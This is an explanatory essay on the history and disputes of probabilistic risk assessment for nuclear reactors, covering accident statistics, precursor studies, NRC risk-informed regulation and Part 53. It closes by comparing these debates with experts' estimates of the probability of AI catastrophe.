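| 1 in 100,000 (often quoted before Fukushima) | 0.2 | 1 in 870 | 1 in 13 million |
| 1 in a million | 0.02 | 1 in 760,000 | practically zero |

A result with an 8% chance counts against the study but does not refute it. Six accidents would be much stronger evidence against it, but it isn't clear that all six are the kind of event the study predicted. Rasmussen's team assumed that a core either melted completely or not at all, whereas the 1969 accident at Saint-Laurent melted only 50 kilograms of fuel.

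Downer and Ramana wrote that the rate of catastrophic accidents has exceeded official assessments "by orders-of-magnitude". That is true of the one-in-a-million figures. But the rate is three to six times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate, and the study's upper bound fits the record well.

#### Which reactors did the estimates describe?

An accident counts against an estimate only if the estimate covered the kind of machine that failed. In an example Raju gives from aviation, Boeing estimated that the lithium-ion batteries on its 787 airliner would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours, but they did so twice in 52,000. The estimate and the failures concerned the same aircraft, so the estimate was almost certainly wrong.

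The reactor record is harder to use because Rasmussen's team meant its results to cover only about 100 American reactors, and Chernobyl was a Soviet reactor of a very different type. The American fleet has run for more than 4,000 reactor-years with one core melt, at Three Mile Island. At the study's rate, the chance of at least one core melt in 4,000 reactor-years is about 18%, so the accident is not strong evidence against the study.

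Critics could point out that Three Mile Island happened when large American reactors had run for fewer than 400 reactor-years, a period in which the study's rate implies only about a 2% chance of a core melt. But almost any estimate looks too low if the count ends just after an accident.

Manufacturers have mostly claimed the lowest rates for new designs. None of the reactors that melted was an AP1000, so the accidents challenge Westinghouse's figure only indirectly, by raising doubts about the method behind it. They are stronger evidence against the figure of one in 100,000, because people quoted it for reactors in general, including those at Fukushima.

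#### Is Fukushima one accident or three?

Raju's main analysis counts the three reactor meltdowns at Fukushima separately, which gives eight accidents instead of six. He does this because each reactor also contributes its own operating years to the total. That is a sensible way to calculate the average number of reactors lost per reactor-year.

Counting the three Fukushima Daiichi meltdowns separately is the wrong way to work out how surprising the accident record is, because the formula assumes that core melts are independent. One tsunami cut the power to all three reactors, so the second and third meltdowns add little evidence beyond the first.

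Raju's own example from Fukushima shows how badly an assumption of independence can fail. The tsunami disabled 12 of the complex's 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a one in ten chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of losing exactly 12 would be 13 × 0.1¹² × 0.9, or about one in 85 billion. Raju also ran his calculations with Fukushima counted as a single accident, and those results are fairer.

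### Estimating the rate from past accidents

Several researchers have tried to estimate the accident rate from history instead of fault trees. In *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*, Bizet and Lévêque (2016) associate past events with a rate of one major accident per 10,000 reactor-years, and PRA with one per million. For a fleet of 400 reactors, that is the difference between a major accident every 25 years and one every 2,500 years.

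#### Raju's test of the manufacturers' figures

Raju did not try to find the true rate, for which he thought the data too thin. He asked how likely it is that the true rate is as low as the manufacturers claim. He began by treating every rate as equally likely, then used Bayes' theorem to revise this in the light of the accidents. After *n* accidents in *T* reactor-years, the probability that the true rate is below some very low figure *r* is approximately:

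(*rT*)ⁿ⁺¹ ÷ (*n* + 1)!

For the AP1000, he used a Westinghouse estimate of about 5 core melts in 10 million reactor-years. Multiplying by 15,247 reactor-years gives 0.0078 expected core melts. For six accidents, raising that number to the seventh power and dividing by 5,040 gives a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹.

To allow for improvements in reactors, Raju let the accident rate fall exponentially as the industry gained experience, up to a 50-fold improvement since the early commercial reactors. This raised the probability to about one in a trillion. He also assumed that French reactors were twice as safe as the rest, but the French manufacturer's figure for its new design remained just as implausible. He concluded that the record had "conclusively falsified" the industry's claims.

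That conclusion is too strong, because much of it comes from the limit of 50. Six accidents in 15,247 reactor-years is about one per 2,500 reactor-years. Westinghouse's figure is roughly 770 times lower, so the company is in effect claiming that its new reactor is hundreds of times safer than the old ones. An analyst who assumes that reactors can have improved at most 50-fold has rejected that claim before looking at any accidents. Raju said that readers could choose a different limit and acknowledged that the choice affected the numbers.

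His calculation does show that the burden of proof is on those who defend the AP1000 figure. The figure is credible only with strong independent evidence of a several-hundred-fold improvement, and the main evidence offered is the PRA, which the critics dispute.

The same arithmetic shows why a clean national record is weak evidence of safety. India's prime minister called the safety record of the country's reactors "impeccable" after 335 reactor-years. By Raju's count, India had reached 394 reactor-years without a major accident. Even at a rate of one major accident per 1,000 reactor-years, a country would have a 67% chance of reaching 394 reactor-years without one.

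#### Four models, ten accidents

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2014), in *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?*, examined improvement over time more directly by comparing four statistical models. Their 2012 working paper, *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, used a list of ten core melts between 1959 and 2011, including Fukushima. They ran each model with and without Fukushima.

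| Model | Core melts per 100,000 reactor-years, before Fukushima | After Fukushima |
|---|---|---|
| The rate never changes | 62 | 67 |
| The rate never changes, and the analyst starts from a PRA estimate | 41 | 44 |
| The rate falls steadily each year | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Recent years count for more than earlier ones | 4.4 | 195 |

The first two models treat a reactor from 1959 as equivalent to one from 2011, so another accident changes their estimates little. In the third, the accident rate fell by about 11% a year. Fukushima tripled that model's estimate, which had been about one in 100,000. A defender of PRA could have used the earlier figure to argue that the method had been right all along about modern reactors.

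The decline may partly reflect which accidents are on the list. Half of the ten happened before 1970, when there were few reactors, and some of those were at experimental reactors, such as the Sodium Reactor Experiment in California. The end of risky experiments would produce a decline even if commercial plants had become no safer.

The two economists preferred the fourth model. They argued that a fleet changes slowly because reactors last for decades, so an accident at one plant reveals weaknesses that others still share. In this model, evidence loses about a fifth of its weight each year. But the result is hard to believe as a forecast. At 195 core melts per 100,000 reactor-years, a fleet of 433 reactors would have about 0.8 core melts a year, and there were none in 2012. The model lowers its estimate after each quiet year, so its high figure applies only to the immediate aftermath of an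 accident. The paper also gives two different sizes for the jump, tenfold in the abstract and 44-fold in the results.

After Fukushima, the highest of the four estimates was about 60 times the lowest, although all four were based on the same ten accidents. Critics who reject PRA because its results depend on the analyst's assumptions face the same problem when they use the accident record instead.

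Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *How safe is nuclear power?*, estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no sign of learning, depending on which list of accidents they used. They thought more than one core melt could occur within the next decade. Their rate implies about 1.5 core melts in the 5,400 reactor-years from 2013 to 2025, but none occurred. If their rate was right, there was about a 23% chance of that happening, so it is only weak evidence against their estimate.

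#### Fewer accidents, larger losses

Core melts are so rare that a single decision about which to include can change the answer. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, addressed this problem by collecting 174 events of many kinds from reactors, uranium mines, fuel factories and transport. They included any accident that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage, and measured severity in dollars, adding $6 million for each death.

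For accidents costing at least $20 million, they found that the rate per reactor fell substantially from the 1970s and then levelled off after Chernobyl at 2 or 3 per 1,000 reactor-years, or about one accident a year worldwide. The median cost also fell after 1980, from $283 million to $77 million.

The largest accidents did not shrink in the same way. In the pattern that fitted the data after 1980, an accident ten times as costly is only about 3.5 times as rare. Rare disasters therefore dominate the total damage, and Fukushima alone accounted for nearly 60% of it since 1946. Wheatley and his colleagues estimated a 50% chance of another accident as costly as Three Mile Island within 10 years, as costly as Chernobyl within 27 and as costly as Fukushima within 50, but they warned of "tremendous estimation uncertainty".

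The published 2017 article covered 216 events, and its forecasts were somewhat milder. According to ISHN's *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say*, it forecast that disasters on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima were more likely than not to occur once or twice a century.

These findings partly support both the industry and its critics. The industry did learn, since accidents became less frequent. But the data do not support the conclusion that the danger of a catastrophe fell equally fast, which a regulator could have drawn from the falling number of accidents. However, the estimates of the largest losses are based on very few events, and dollar costs depend partly on how a government responds, for example by ordering an evacuation.

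Wheatley and colleagues also set out PRA specialists' replies, one of which is that most PRAs were never meant to cover everything. Many leave out external events such as earthquakes or consider only normal operation. These omissions make it unfair to the analyst to compare such an estimate with accidents from all causes, but they are an equally good reason not to quote the estimate to the public as the chance of an accident.

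Another reply is that each accident changes the reactors that follow. After the chain reaction in a small experimental reactor in Idaho went out of control, designers adopted the rule that a rise in power should tend to slow the reaction down. Three Mile Island led to full-scale simulators of individual plants' control rooms. On this view, no one can measure a single accident rate for reactors, because the reactors keep changing.

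Wheatley and his colleagues answered that insurers face the same difficulty with every client who learns from a loss, and still set prices. This answer is fair for small and medium losses, which insurers see often, but less convincing for an accident like Fukushima, where insurers usually cap what they will pay.

### Learning from near misses

The NRC's precursor program was another way to get more data, without mixing Soviet reactors or uranium mines with American power plants. Its first major report, in 1982, covered the same kinds of reactor in the same decade as the analysis by Rasmussen's team.

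*Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982) describes how Minarick, Kukielka and their colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory screened about 19,400 reports that utilities had filed on incidents between 1969 and 1979. They examined 529 in detail, classed 169 as precursors and judged 52 to be significant.

They estimated the accident rate by counting each precursor as a fraction of an accident, based on how likely it had been to end in severe core damage. Ten incidents that each had a one in ten chance would count as about one accident, and Three Mile Island counted as one.

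The estimated rate was between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, or 34 to 90 times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate for core melts. Three Mile Island accounted for about half of this rate. The other large contributions came from the Browns Ferry fire and a loss of instruments at the Rancho Seco plant in California in 1978.

William Cottrell, who directed the Oak Ridge centre responsible for the work, was cautious about the total. He asked if anyone in early 1979 could have said whether an accident like Three Mile Island would happen every four years or every 100. A rough check suggested the estimate might be two or three times too low, or 10 to 100 times too high.

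Many of the failure rates that Minarick and Kukielka found for individual safety systems were within a factor of ten of those in the Reactor Safety Study. *Interim Research Information Letter 136* (Minogue, 1983), an NRC memorandum, attributed the significant differences between the two kinds of estimate partly to failures with a shared cause and to subtle interactions that PRAs could not yet model. This explanation supports one of the critics' main technical complaints.

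#### The industry's reply

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry had set up after Three Mile Island, reviewed the precursor report and concluded in September 1982 that the report's estimate was 30 times too high. Dividing by 30 gives between 6 and 15 cases per 100,000 reactor-years, close to the Reactor Safety Study's original figure.

Minogue describes how the institute's analysis differed from Oak Ridge's. Some of the institute's points were reasonable. It argued that the Oak Ridge event trees were too general to reflect each plant's equipment, that some of the incidents were irrelevant, and that operators deserved more credit for improvising. The Lewis review had already made this last point about Rasmussen's team.

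The institute also allowed for the repairs and new rules that followed the accidents. That makes sense for predicting the 1980s, but it cannot show that the 1970s estimates were right, because plants then did not have those repairs.

The institute's choice to add reactor-years up to 1982 without adding any precursors from 1979 to 1982 is harder to defend, because it automatically lowers the rate. Oak Ridge's draft report on 1980 and 1981 listed 56 significant events.

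After the reviews, Oak Ridge reduced its estimate for 1969 to 1979 only slightly, to between 1.3 and 3.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. Its preliminary figure for 1980 and 1981 was much lower, about 2.5 per 10,000. Oak Ridge's later report, *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, also found a decline. By then the estimates in published PRAs for individual plants averaged about 3 per 10,000, roughly six times Rasmussen's estimate and equal to his upper bound. The two methods therefore gave similar results, partly because PRA analysts had raised their figures.

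Minogue thought the total was the least reliable result of the precursor work, because each step from an observed failure to a melted core relied more on calculation and less on observation. He considered the list of dangerous incidents more useful than the rate.

*Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum 2017) compared the industry's and the NRC's risk estimates for the ten most serious accident precursors and found that the industry's averaged 11.8% of the NRC's. For ten serious safety violations after 2000, the average was 12.7%. Lochbaum concluded that the gap had hardly narrowed.

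One of the ten precursors Lochbaum compared was Three Mile Island, where both the industry and the NRC put the chance of core damage at 100%. For the other nine, the industry's figures averaged only about 2% of the NRC's, a gap of about 50-fold. Including Three Mile Island reduced the average gap to eightfold. Lochbaum also chose violations that the NRC had placed in its two most serious categories, which tends to select cases where the NRC's figure was high. Even so, an eightfold difference over the same events is large for a method that regulators use to decide how serious a violation is.

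### The critics' own forecasts

The UCS forecast more than 14,000 deaths from American nuclear accidents before 2000 if the country pursued a large nuclear program, according to Brown's November 1977 Harvard Crimson article, *Cambridge-Based Scientists Predict Nuclear Related Deaths*. Henry Kendall said to expect "one or two or three major nuclear accidents" by 2000.

Only one American power reactor had a major accident in that period, at Three Mile Island, and little radioactivity escaped. If "major" means a melted core, Kendall was right about the number of accidents. But the forecast of 14,000 deaths was far too high, because that many deaths would require at least one very large release of radioactivity, and there was none.

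The UCS forecast assumed that as many as 1,000 plants could be running by 2000. If the fleet had grown steadily from 63 plants in 1977 to 1,000, it would have run for about 12,000 reactor-years. The United States had only 108 plants in 1997, and the real total was about 2,000 reactor-years. Scaled down to match, the forecast becomes about 2,300 deaths and between 0.2 and 0.5 major accidents. Even if the UCS had the accident rate right, the chance of no major accident would have been between 60% and 85%, so the American record barely tests that rate.

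The worldwide record is a better test of the rate, though a rough one. The UCS's range of one to three accidents in 12,000 reactor-years is equivalent to one accident every 4,000 to 12,000 reactor-years. Chernobyl and Fukushima both released large amounts of radioactivity, and two such accidents in 20,600 reactor-years is about one in 10,000, which is within that range. Excluding Chernobyl because of its design lowers the rate to one in 20,600, which is below the range.

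Douglas Cooper, a Harvard assistant professor who had advised the NRC, objected at the time that the Reactor Safety Study would, if anything, overstate the consequences of an accident. He said, for example, that it had assumed some of the worst possible weather instead of average conditions. This is hard to reconcile with the study's own account, in which the team tried many different weather conditions. His objection also concerned how many people an accident would kill, not the UCS's estimate of how often accidents would happen.

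The UCS also forecast a 1% chance of an accident that would kill nearly 100,000 people. No such accident happened, but that outcome was 99% likely under the UCS's own forecast.

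## How did the practice change, and what is still disputed?

The accident record could not settle the argument, so the NRC had to decide how far to rely on estimates that nobody could confirm. At first its staff hardly dared to use them. Wellock's short history for the NRC, *The Reactor Safety Study: The Birth, Death and Rebirth of PRA*, quotes Tom Murley, a senior official, who recalled that the commission's January 1979 statement "had a chilling effect on the staff".

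The commissions that investigated the Three Mile Island accident called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, described PRA as important for licensing reviews, new designs and decisions about what to inspect. Wellock thinks the method became more useful once officials stopped using it to try to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies.

In the 1980s the NRC often used PRA to justify new requirements. PRAs repeatedly ranked a complete loss of electricity among the main routes to core damage, and in 1988 the agency ordered every plant to show that it could cool its core for a set period without alternating current. That year it also asked owners to look for weaknesses in their own plants, and every owner chose to use a PRA. These plant-by-plant studies dealt with the Lewis review's complaint about extrapolating from two plants.

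### Risk-informed regulation

In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC said it would use PRA more in all its regulatory work, as far as the methods and data allowed, to complement its older, deterministic approach. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) defines deterministic rules as those that assess safety without considering how probable an event is. For example, a rule may require two cooling systems no matter how unlikely the first is to fail.

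In risk-informed regulation, PRA results are one input to a decision, alongside engineering rules and safety margins. The NRC distinguished this from "risk-based" regulation, in which decisions would rest on the numerical results alone. This distinction was its main answer to the criticism that PRA gave false certainty.

Regulatory Guide 1.174, issued in 1998, explains how to combine the inputs when an owner asks to change its licence, perhaps to test a valve less often. The owner has to show that the plant will still meet the regulations (unless it is asking for an exemption), keep adequate safety margins and keep several layers of protection, a principle called defence in depth. The owner must also monitor the effects of the change. Finally, any increase in calculated risk must be small:

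| Increase in core damage per million reactor-years | NRC's usual response |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Considers the request, unless the plant's total may be well over 100 |
| 1 to 10 | Considers the request if the plant's total is below 100 |
| More than 10 | Does not normally consider the request |

The limits for a large early release of radioactivity are ten times stricter.

The NRC partly avoided the problem of unreliable estimates of total risk by concentrating on changes in risk. If an analyst has left out earthquakes, the estimates before and after a change to the plant will usually be too low by about the same amount, so the difference between them may still be right. But this doesn't work if the omission involves the equipment the owner wants to change.

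The owner of the plant with two backup generators might ask to test them less often, which would raise each generator's chance of failing from 3% to 4%. If the generators fail independently, the core damage frequency rises by 7 per million years, from 9 to 16, so the NRC would consider the request. If they share 5% of their failures, it rises by 11, from 23 to 34, and the NRC normally would not consider the request.

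The NRC also conceded in the guide that it is "difficult (if not impossible)" to estimate the size of a risk that nobody has analysed. It relied on defence in depth to address this completeness problem, so that if an analyst missed an accident path, the plant should still have other protections that the owner wasn't allowed to trade away.

### Lochbaum's test

Lochbaum argued in *Failing the Grade* (2000) that existing PRAs were too poor even for this limited role. He criticized, among other things, their assumption that plants always meet the rules. Owners reported between 1,178 and 2,895 violations a year from 1987 to 1997. Nine reactors were shut throughout 1997 while their owners repaired safety equipment, and the PRAs for all nine had assumed that the plants met the rules.

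The number of violations is weak evidence, because Lochbaum did not say how many could have contributed to a core melt. The nine long shutdowns are more worrying, since owners do not usually keep a reactor shut for a year over paperwork problems.

#### Design errors

Owners also reported 3,540 design errors from 1985 to 1994, about three a year for each reactor. At an NRC meeting in January 1999, Lochbaum said that PRAs did not account for design failures. When the chairman, Shirley Ann Jackson, asked the agency's research director, Ashok Thadani, about this, he agreed and called it "a recognized weakness". Thadani said that a design failure is a "blunder" and not a random event, and that analysts can't treat it probabilistically because a plant either has the problem or it doesn't.

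Thadani's explanation is unconvincing if probabilities are degrees of belief, as Apostolakis argued, because analysts can then state how likely they think a hidden flaw is. Suppose they think there is a 1% chance that both backup generators share a flaw that would stop them in a real emergency. The chance of losing both is then:

0.01 + (0.99 × 0.0009) = about 0.011

The core damage frequency rises from 9 to about 109 per million years. It is hard to find a defensible figure to replace the 1%. Engineers correct the flaws they discover, and many of the 3,540 flaws may have been harmless. But an analyst who leaves out design errors has in effect set the figure to zero, which is harder to defend than a rough guess.

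Lochbaum's best example was a backup system that shuts down a boiling water reactor by injecting a neutron-absorbing liquid. The owner of the Susquehanna plant had calculated that the system would fail once in 16,666 attempts. Lochbaum calculated that if all 35 American boiling water reactors had this failure rate, routine tests would find a failed system once every 40 to 120 years. But he found three reports of disabled systems between December 1996 and August 1998, one of them from Susquehanna.

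Workers dismantling the Big Rock Point plant in Michigan found a severed pipe that had disabled the system for 13 to 18 years. Evidently the plant's tests could not detect the break. The other two reports are less decisive, because an owner must declare equipment inoperable if it falls short of its specification, even if it might have worked.

#### Identical plants, different risks

Lochbaum also compared two plants built from the same blueprints, Wolf Creek in Kansas and Callaway in Missouri. The most likely cause of core damage at Callaway was a burst pipe that flooded Room 3101, which is full of electrical equipment. Wolf Creek has the same room, but its owner calculated that a flood there was 10 times less likely to damage the core. A small leak from the reactor's cooling system was 20 times less likely to damage the core at Wolf Creek than at Callaway.

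Lochbaum attributed the gap between the two plants' results to different methods and assumptions, though the plants might have had different procedures or drains. Such gaps are a serious problem for risk-informed regulation. The NRC had long said that PRA was more reliable for ranking dangers than for estimating the total risk. But if the ranking depends on who did the analysis, an owner may reduce testing on equipment that a different analyst would have ranked near the top.

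His other comparisons were less damaging. The total estimates for the two neighbouring Indian Point reactors in New York were only 27% apart, which is very close for PRA. He also complained that analysts assumed a reactor's pressure vessel could never break, although Rasmussen's team had estimated the probability of a break.

#### Who benefits from the numbers?

Lochbaum complained more broadly that owners used PRA mostly to do less work. The NRC had allowed the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa to test certain valves every ten years instead of every two. He quoted NRC staff who wrote in 1998 that it might be "very difficult" to show that risk-informed changes would substantially increase protection. That was partly a legal point, because the agency normally has to show such an increase before it can force a change on owners. The changes would therefore be voluntary, and owners had little reason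 to take on extra work.

Lochbaum argued that, while the probabilities remain unknown, owners should take every possible precaution instead of every reasonable one. No owner could do that, since it is always possible to add another pump. Someone has to choose among precautions, which requires some idea of which accidents are more likely. Lochbaum seems to have accepted this. Five of his six recommendations were to improve, check or publish PRAs, and the sixth was to stop using the results to define acceptable performance until the NRC had carried out the other five.

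### What later standards fixed

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published the first industry standard for reactor PRAs in 2002, and the NRC endorsed it, with some reservations, in 2004. In 2009 the society and the American Nuclear Society published a combined version that also covered fires and earthquakes. Before an owner relies on a PRA for a licence change, a team of outside analysts normally checks it against the standard and lists the shortcomings.

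| Complaint in *Failing the Grade* | Later practice |
|---|---|
| PRAs have no minimum standard | Largely met by the 2002 standard and its successors |
| Owners define core damage differently | Met: the standard has a common definition |
| PRAs go out of date | Largely met: owners must keep a PRA in line with the plant if they use it for licensing |
| Analysts assume too much of workers | Partly met: analysts must go through procedures with plant staff and consider whether workers have the instruments they need |
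| Analysts ignore ageing | Partly met: plant records reveal wear that has already caused failures, but not wear still to come |
| Analysts ignore design errors | Mostly unmet |
| PRAs omit stored fuel and harm to the public | Mostly unmet: a typical plant PRA stops at core damage and large early releases |
| The public cannot see up-to-date PRAs | Mostly unmet: owners keep the full models |

The practice described in the fourth row would probably have caught the missing temperature gauge at Susquehanna. Peer review also addresses the Lewis group's complaint that nobody could properly check the Reactor Safety Study. But the reviewers are mostly analysts from other utilities and consulting firms, who are likely to share the owner's methods and blind spots. The standards also did not close the gap between the industry's risk estimates and the NRC's, and Lochbaum still found that gap in 2017.

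### Apostolakis's defence and Bier's obstacles

Apostolakis answered the critics of PRA in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* He argued that an analyst who works through thousands of combinations of failures will notice interactions that traditional methods miss. Designers who rely on safety margins alone may not know whether the margins are large enough or in the right places. He gave examples of PRA's practical benefits for nuclear plants, spacecraft and a chemical weapons incinerator.

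Apostolakis also conceded that PRAs dealt poorly, or not at all, with operators' errors during an accident, software failures, safety culture, and errors in design and manufacturing. Lochbaum listed similar gaps, but the two disagreed about whether the gaps should stop regulators from using the results. Apostolakis thought they should not, because regulators always combine the results with traditional requirements, and he thought critics should judge the combination. His answer is good as long as the traditional requirements stay in place.

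*Challenges to the Acceptance of Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (1999), by Vicki Bier, a risk analyst at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes why people resist the method. Two of the obstacles are its heavy reliance on subjective judgment and the importance of human performance to safety. A standard can require analysts to document their judgments, which makes them easier to challenge but doesn't turn them into measurements, so it is unsurprising that better PRAs did not end the dispute.

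### New rules for new reactors

From 2024 the pressure on traditional requirements came from people who wanted more reactors quickly. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 directed the NRC to regulate efficiently and not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily. On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order giving the agency at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and run a new reactor, and directing it to overhaul its regulations by the end of 2026. By September 2026 the NRC had begun several dozen rulemakings, according to *A ‘wholesale revision’ of US nuclear rules is on the table* (Martucci, 2026).

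One proposal would change the rules on earthquake risk and reduce the reporting of non-emergency events. Analysts use reactor owners' reports to estimate failure rates and find accident precursors, so less reporting could weaken future PRAs, depending on which reports are eliminated.

#### The role of PRA in Part 53

The NRC approved its new licensing rule, Part 53, on March 25, 2026. Developers can choose it instead of Parts 50 and 52, which the agency wrote with large water-cooled reactors in mind. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a legal analysis, describes PRA as "largely complementary" under the older rules but central to Part 53, where it affects emergency planning, security and how safety equipment is classified.

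Under the rule, set out in eCFR's *Analysis requirements*, developers use the analysis to help choose the accidents their design must cope with, decide which equipment matters most and judge whether there are enough layers of protection. They must update it at least every five years. They must also analyse some accidents by deterministic methods, making cautious assumptions and counting only on equipment that meets the strictest requirements.

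Part 53 makes risk analysis more important but does not require a PRA. Developers may use "other systematic risk evaluations" instead, or combine the two. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which supports advanced reactors, had asked for this kind of change, citing the ADVANCE Act. Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* gives the supporters' argument that some new designs lack the data and operating history for a full PRA.

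#### Lyman's objections

Edwin Lyman, the director of nuclear power safety at the UCS, had attacked a similar option in an earlier draft of the rule. In *Comments on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Part 53 Preliminary Proposed Rule Language* (2022), he wrote that "there is no technically valid way to risk-inform licensing without a PRA". He feared that developers would skip the PRA and still get the relaxations that a PRA can justify. He wanted a well-validated analysis, deterministic safeguards to make up for its uncertainties, and, by default, prototype tests of new safety features.

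The UCS had spent the 1970s attacking the first PRA, and it was now insisting that developers do PRAs. These positions are more consistent than they seem, because Lochbaum had also asked for better PRAs. Critics who distrust a calculation may still prefer it to a looser argument whose assumptions are harder to find.

Whether Lyman is right depends on the alternative. An analyst who lacks failure data for a PRA still lacks them after switching to a qualitative method, which may only make the missing data less visible. But a developer could also avoid probabilities by assuming the worst. According to Joslin, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Nuclear power’s new rule book*, the developer would have to assume that every safety system in the plant fails at once, along with the emergency services outside it. If the harm would still be acceptable, nobody needs to know how likely the accident is.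 That might work for a very small reactor, but current worst-case methods do not assume that much.

Lyman also objected to the draft's use of the NRC's 1986 safety goals as binding limits, because he thought they were too loose. A recent PRA of the Vogtle plant in Georgia had found that its cancer risk was a hundredth of the goal. If that is correct, a similar plant could have accidents 100 times as often and still meet the goal. He wanted limits at least ten times stricter, and a new limit on land contamination.

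The final rule does not make the goals binding. Developers propose their own risk measures and targets, which the NRC then reviews. The Breakthrough Institute complains that this leaves "safe enough" undefined, and expects most developers to use the old benchmarks. Lyman wanted a stricter number and the institute wanted a clearer one, but the rule does not set a number that the public can see and dispute in advance.

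#### The case for the rule

Supporters of Part 53 argue that the older rules hold unfamiliar designs to requirements written for other reactors. A reactor cooled by gas or molten salt may not need equipment that a water-cooled reactor does. Under Part 53, the developer has to show that the plant as a whole is safe. The Breakthrough Institute says this is not necessarily easier than following a list of rules.

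In its response to public comments, the NRC (2026) denied that it was lowering safety requirements. One commenter had proposed that a small panel of experts should license each new type of reactor until it had run for five to seven years. The agency agreed that first-of-a-kind designs would be hard to review, but thought early discussions with developers and later inspections could largely deal with the problem.

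Operators would learn from five to seven years of experience how often pumps stick and instruments drift, but they would learn almost nothing directly about the accident rate. Seven reactor-years without an accident shows only that accidents happen less than about once every two years.

Joslin and colleagues, mostly risk researchers at the University of Illinois, agree that classical PRA is inadequate for advanced reactors, because analysts built it on data from water-cooled ones. They want to improve PRA by using computer simulations where records are missing. They expect courts to read "efficient" as requiring the NRC to weigh costs against benefits, which it cannot do properly without probabilities.

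Joslin and colleagues also argue that defence in depth and safety margins partly conflict with efficiency, because an extra layer may cost more than it saves. Acting on this argument would undo much of the settlement that followed the Lewis review. The NRC had kept those layers partly because analysts might have missed something, and a cost-benefit calculation doesn't count the benefit of a barrier stopping an accident that isn't in the PRA. Owners cannot pay for unlimited protection against unknown accidents, as Joslin and colleagues could reply, but deciding how much protection to pay for would require an estimate of what the PRA has missed, and the NRC had already said how difficult that is.

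#### Reactors for AI

Guerra and Khlaaf, two specialists in safety-critical systems, criticized the changes in a November 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. They argued that AI companies' demand for electricity was driving the push for speed. Companies had asked for 5 to 50 gigawatts of extra power by 2028. A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes 10 to 20 years to develop. They thought officials were using a supposed AI arms race to justify looser limits on risk.

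They treated PRA, radiation limits and safety culture as achievements under threat. They also objected to proposals to draft licensing documents with language models. Engineers write a safety case partly to work out for themselves why a plant is safe, and they may miss problems if software produces the argument for them. This worry about completeness is reasonable, although the risk depends on how carefully engineers check and rework the draft.

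Guerra and Khlaaf's evidence is stronger on political pressure than on the probability of accidents. An 18-month deadline leaves reviewers less time to find mistakes, though it does not itself lower a safety standard. Guerra and Khlaaf also warned that a White House order of February 2025 had weakened the NRC's independence by giving the president's budget office oversight of its rulemaking. In response to the general concern about independence, Joslin and colleagues argued that it is only one safeguard among several, and that the Environmental Protection Agency has saved many lives under direct presidential control.

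Their warning about radiation limits proved partly right. The executive order had directed the NRC to reconsider two principles: that any dose of radiation carries a risk proportional to its size, and that owners should keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". In 2026 the agency proposed to keep the first and drop the second. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, Lyman objected that workers and the public could receive higher doses. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) quotes the American Nuclear Society's complaint that the second principle had often led owners to minimize doses without weighing the costs.

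#### Who checks the analysis?

Other changes affect who reviews a new design. In October 2026 the NRC issued a final rule that lets developers rely on an earlier authorization of a demonstration reactor by the Department of Energy or the Department of War, though they must still show how that authorization meets the NRC's requirements. But the Energy Department had rewritten its safety directives, and the Union of Concerned Scientists objected in *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* (2026) that the department had cut hundreds of pages of detailed requirements.

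The executive order also required the NRC to cut its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the legal minimum. The committee's outside experts had questioned the agency's staff about human error in 2000. *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, reported on December 1 that a new rule would end the committee's mandatory review of licence renewals. The NRC had already been granting exemptions from that review. The order may matter more for new designs, because it limits the committee to "novel or noteworthy" issues, which someone else will have to identify before the committee has looked at the design.

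## Which objections recur in disputes over the probability of AI catastrophe?

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on getting AI systems to behave as people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on social media that he thought AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade. AI researchers share such estimates so often that they have a nickname for them, "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom. Hubinger's figure was a personal judgment, whereas Rasmussen's team of 60 people spent three years reaching its estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. Even so, critics made many of the same complaints about both.

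### Where the numbers come from

The best-known estimates come from individuals. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), an Axios article, collects several of them. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the probability of doom at 99.99%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, recently said 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. They may not all be estimating the same thing, because some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

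Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts on the probability of several kinds of catastrophic harm from AI between 2025 and 2030. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for harm from dangerous AI capabilities.

Forecasting tournaments add discussion and rewards. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Over four stages they made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, considered it the best exercise of its kind but thought governments should ignore the results.

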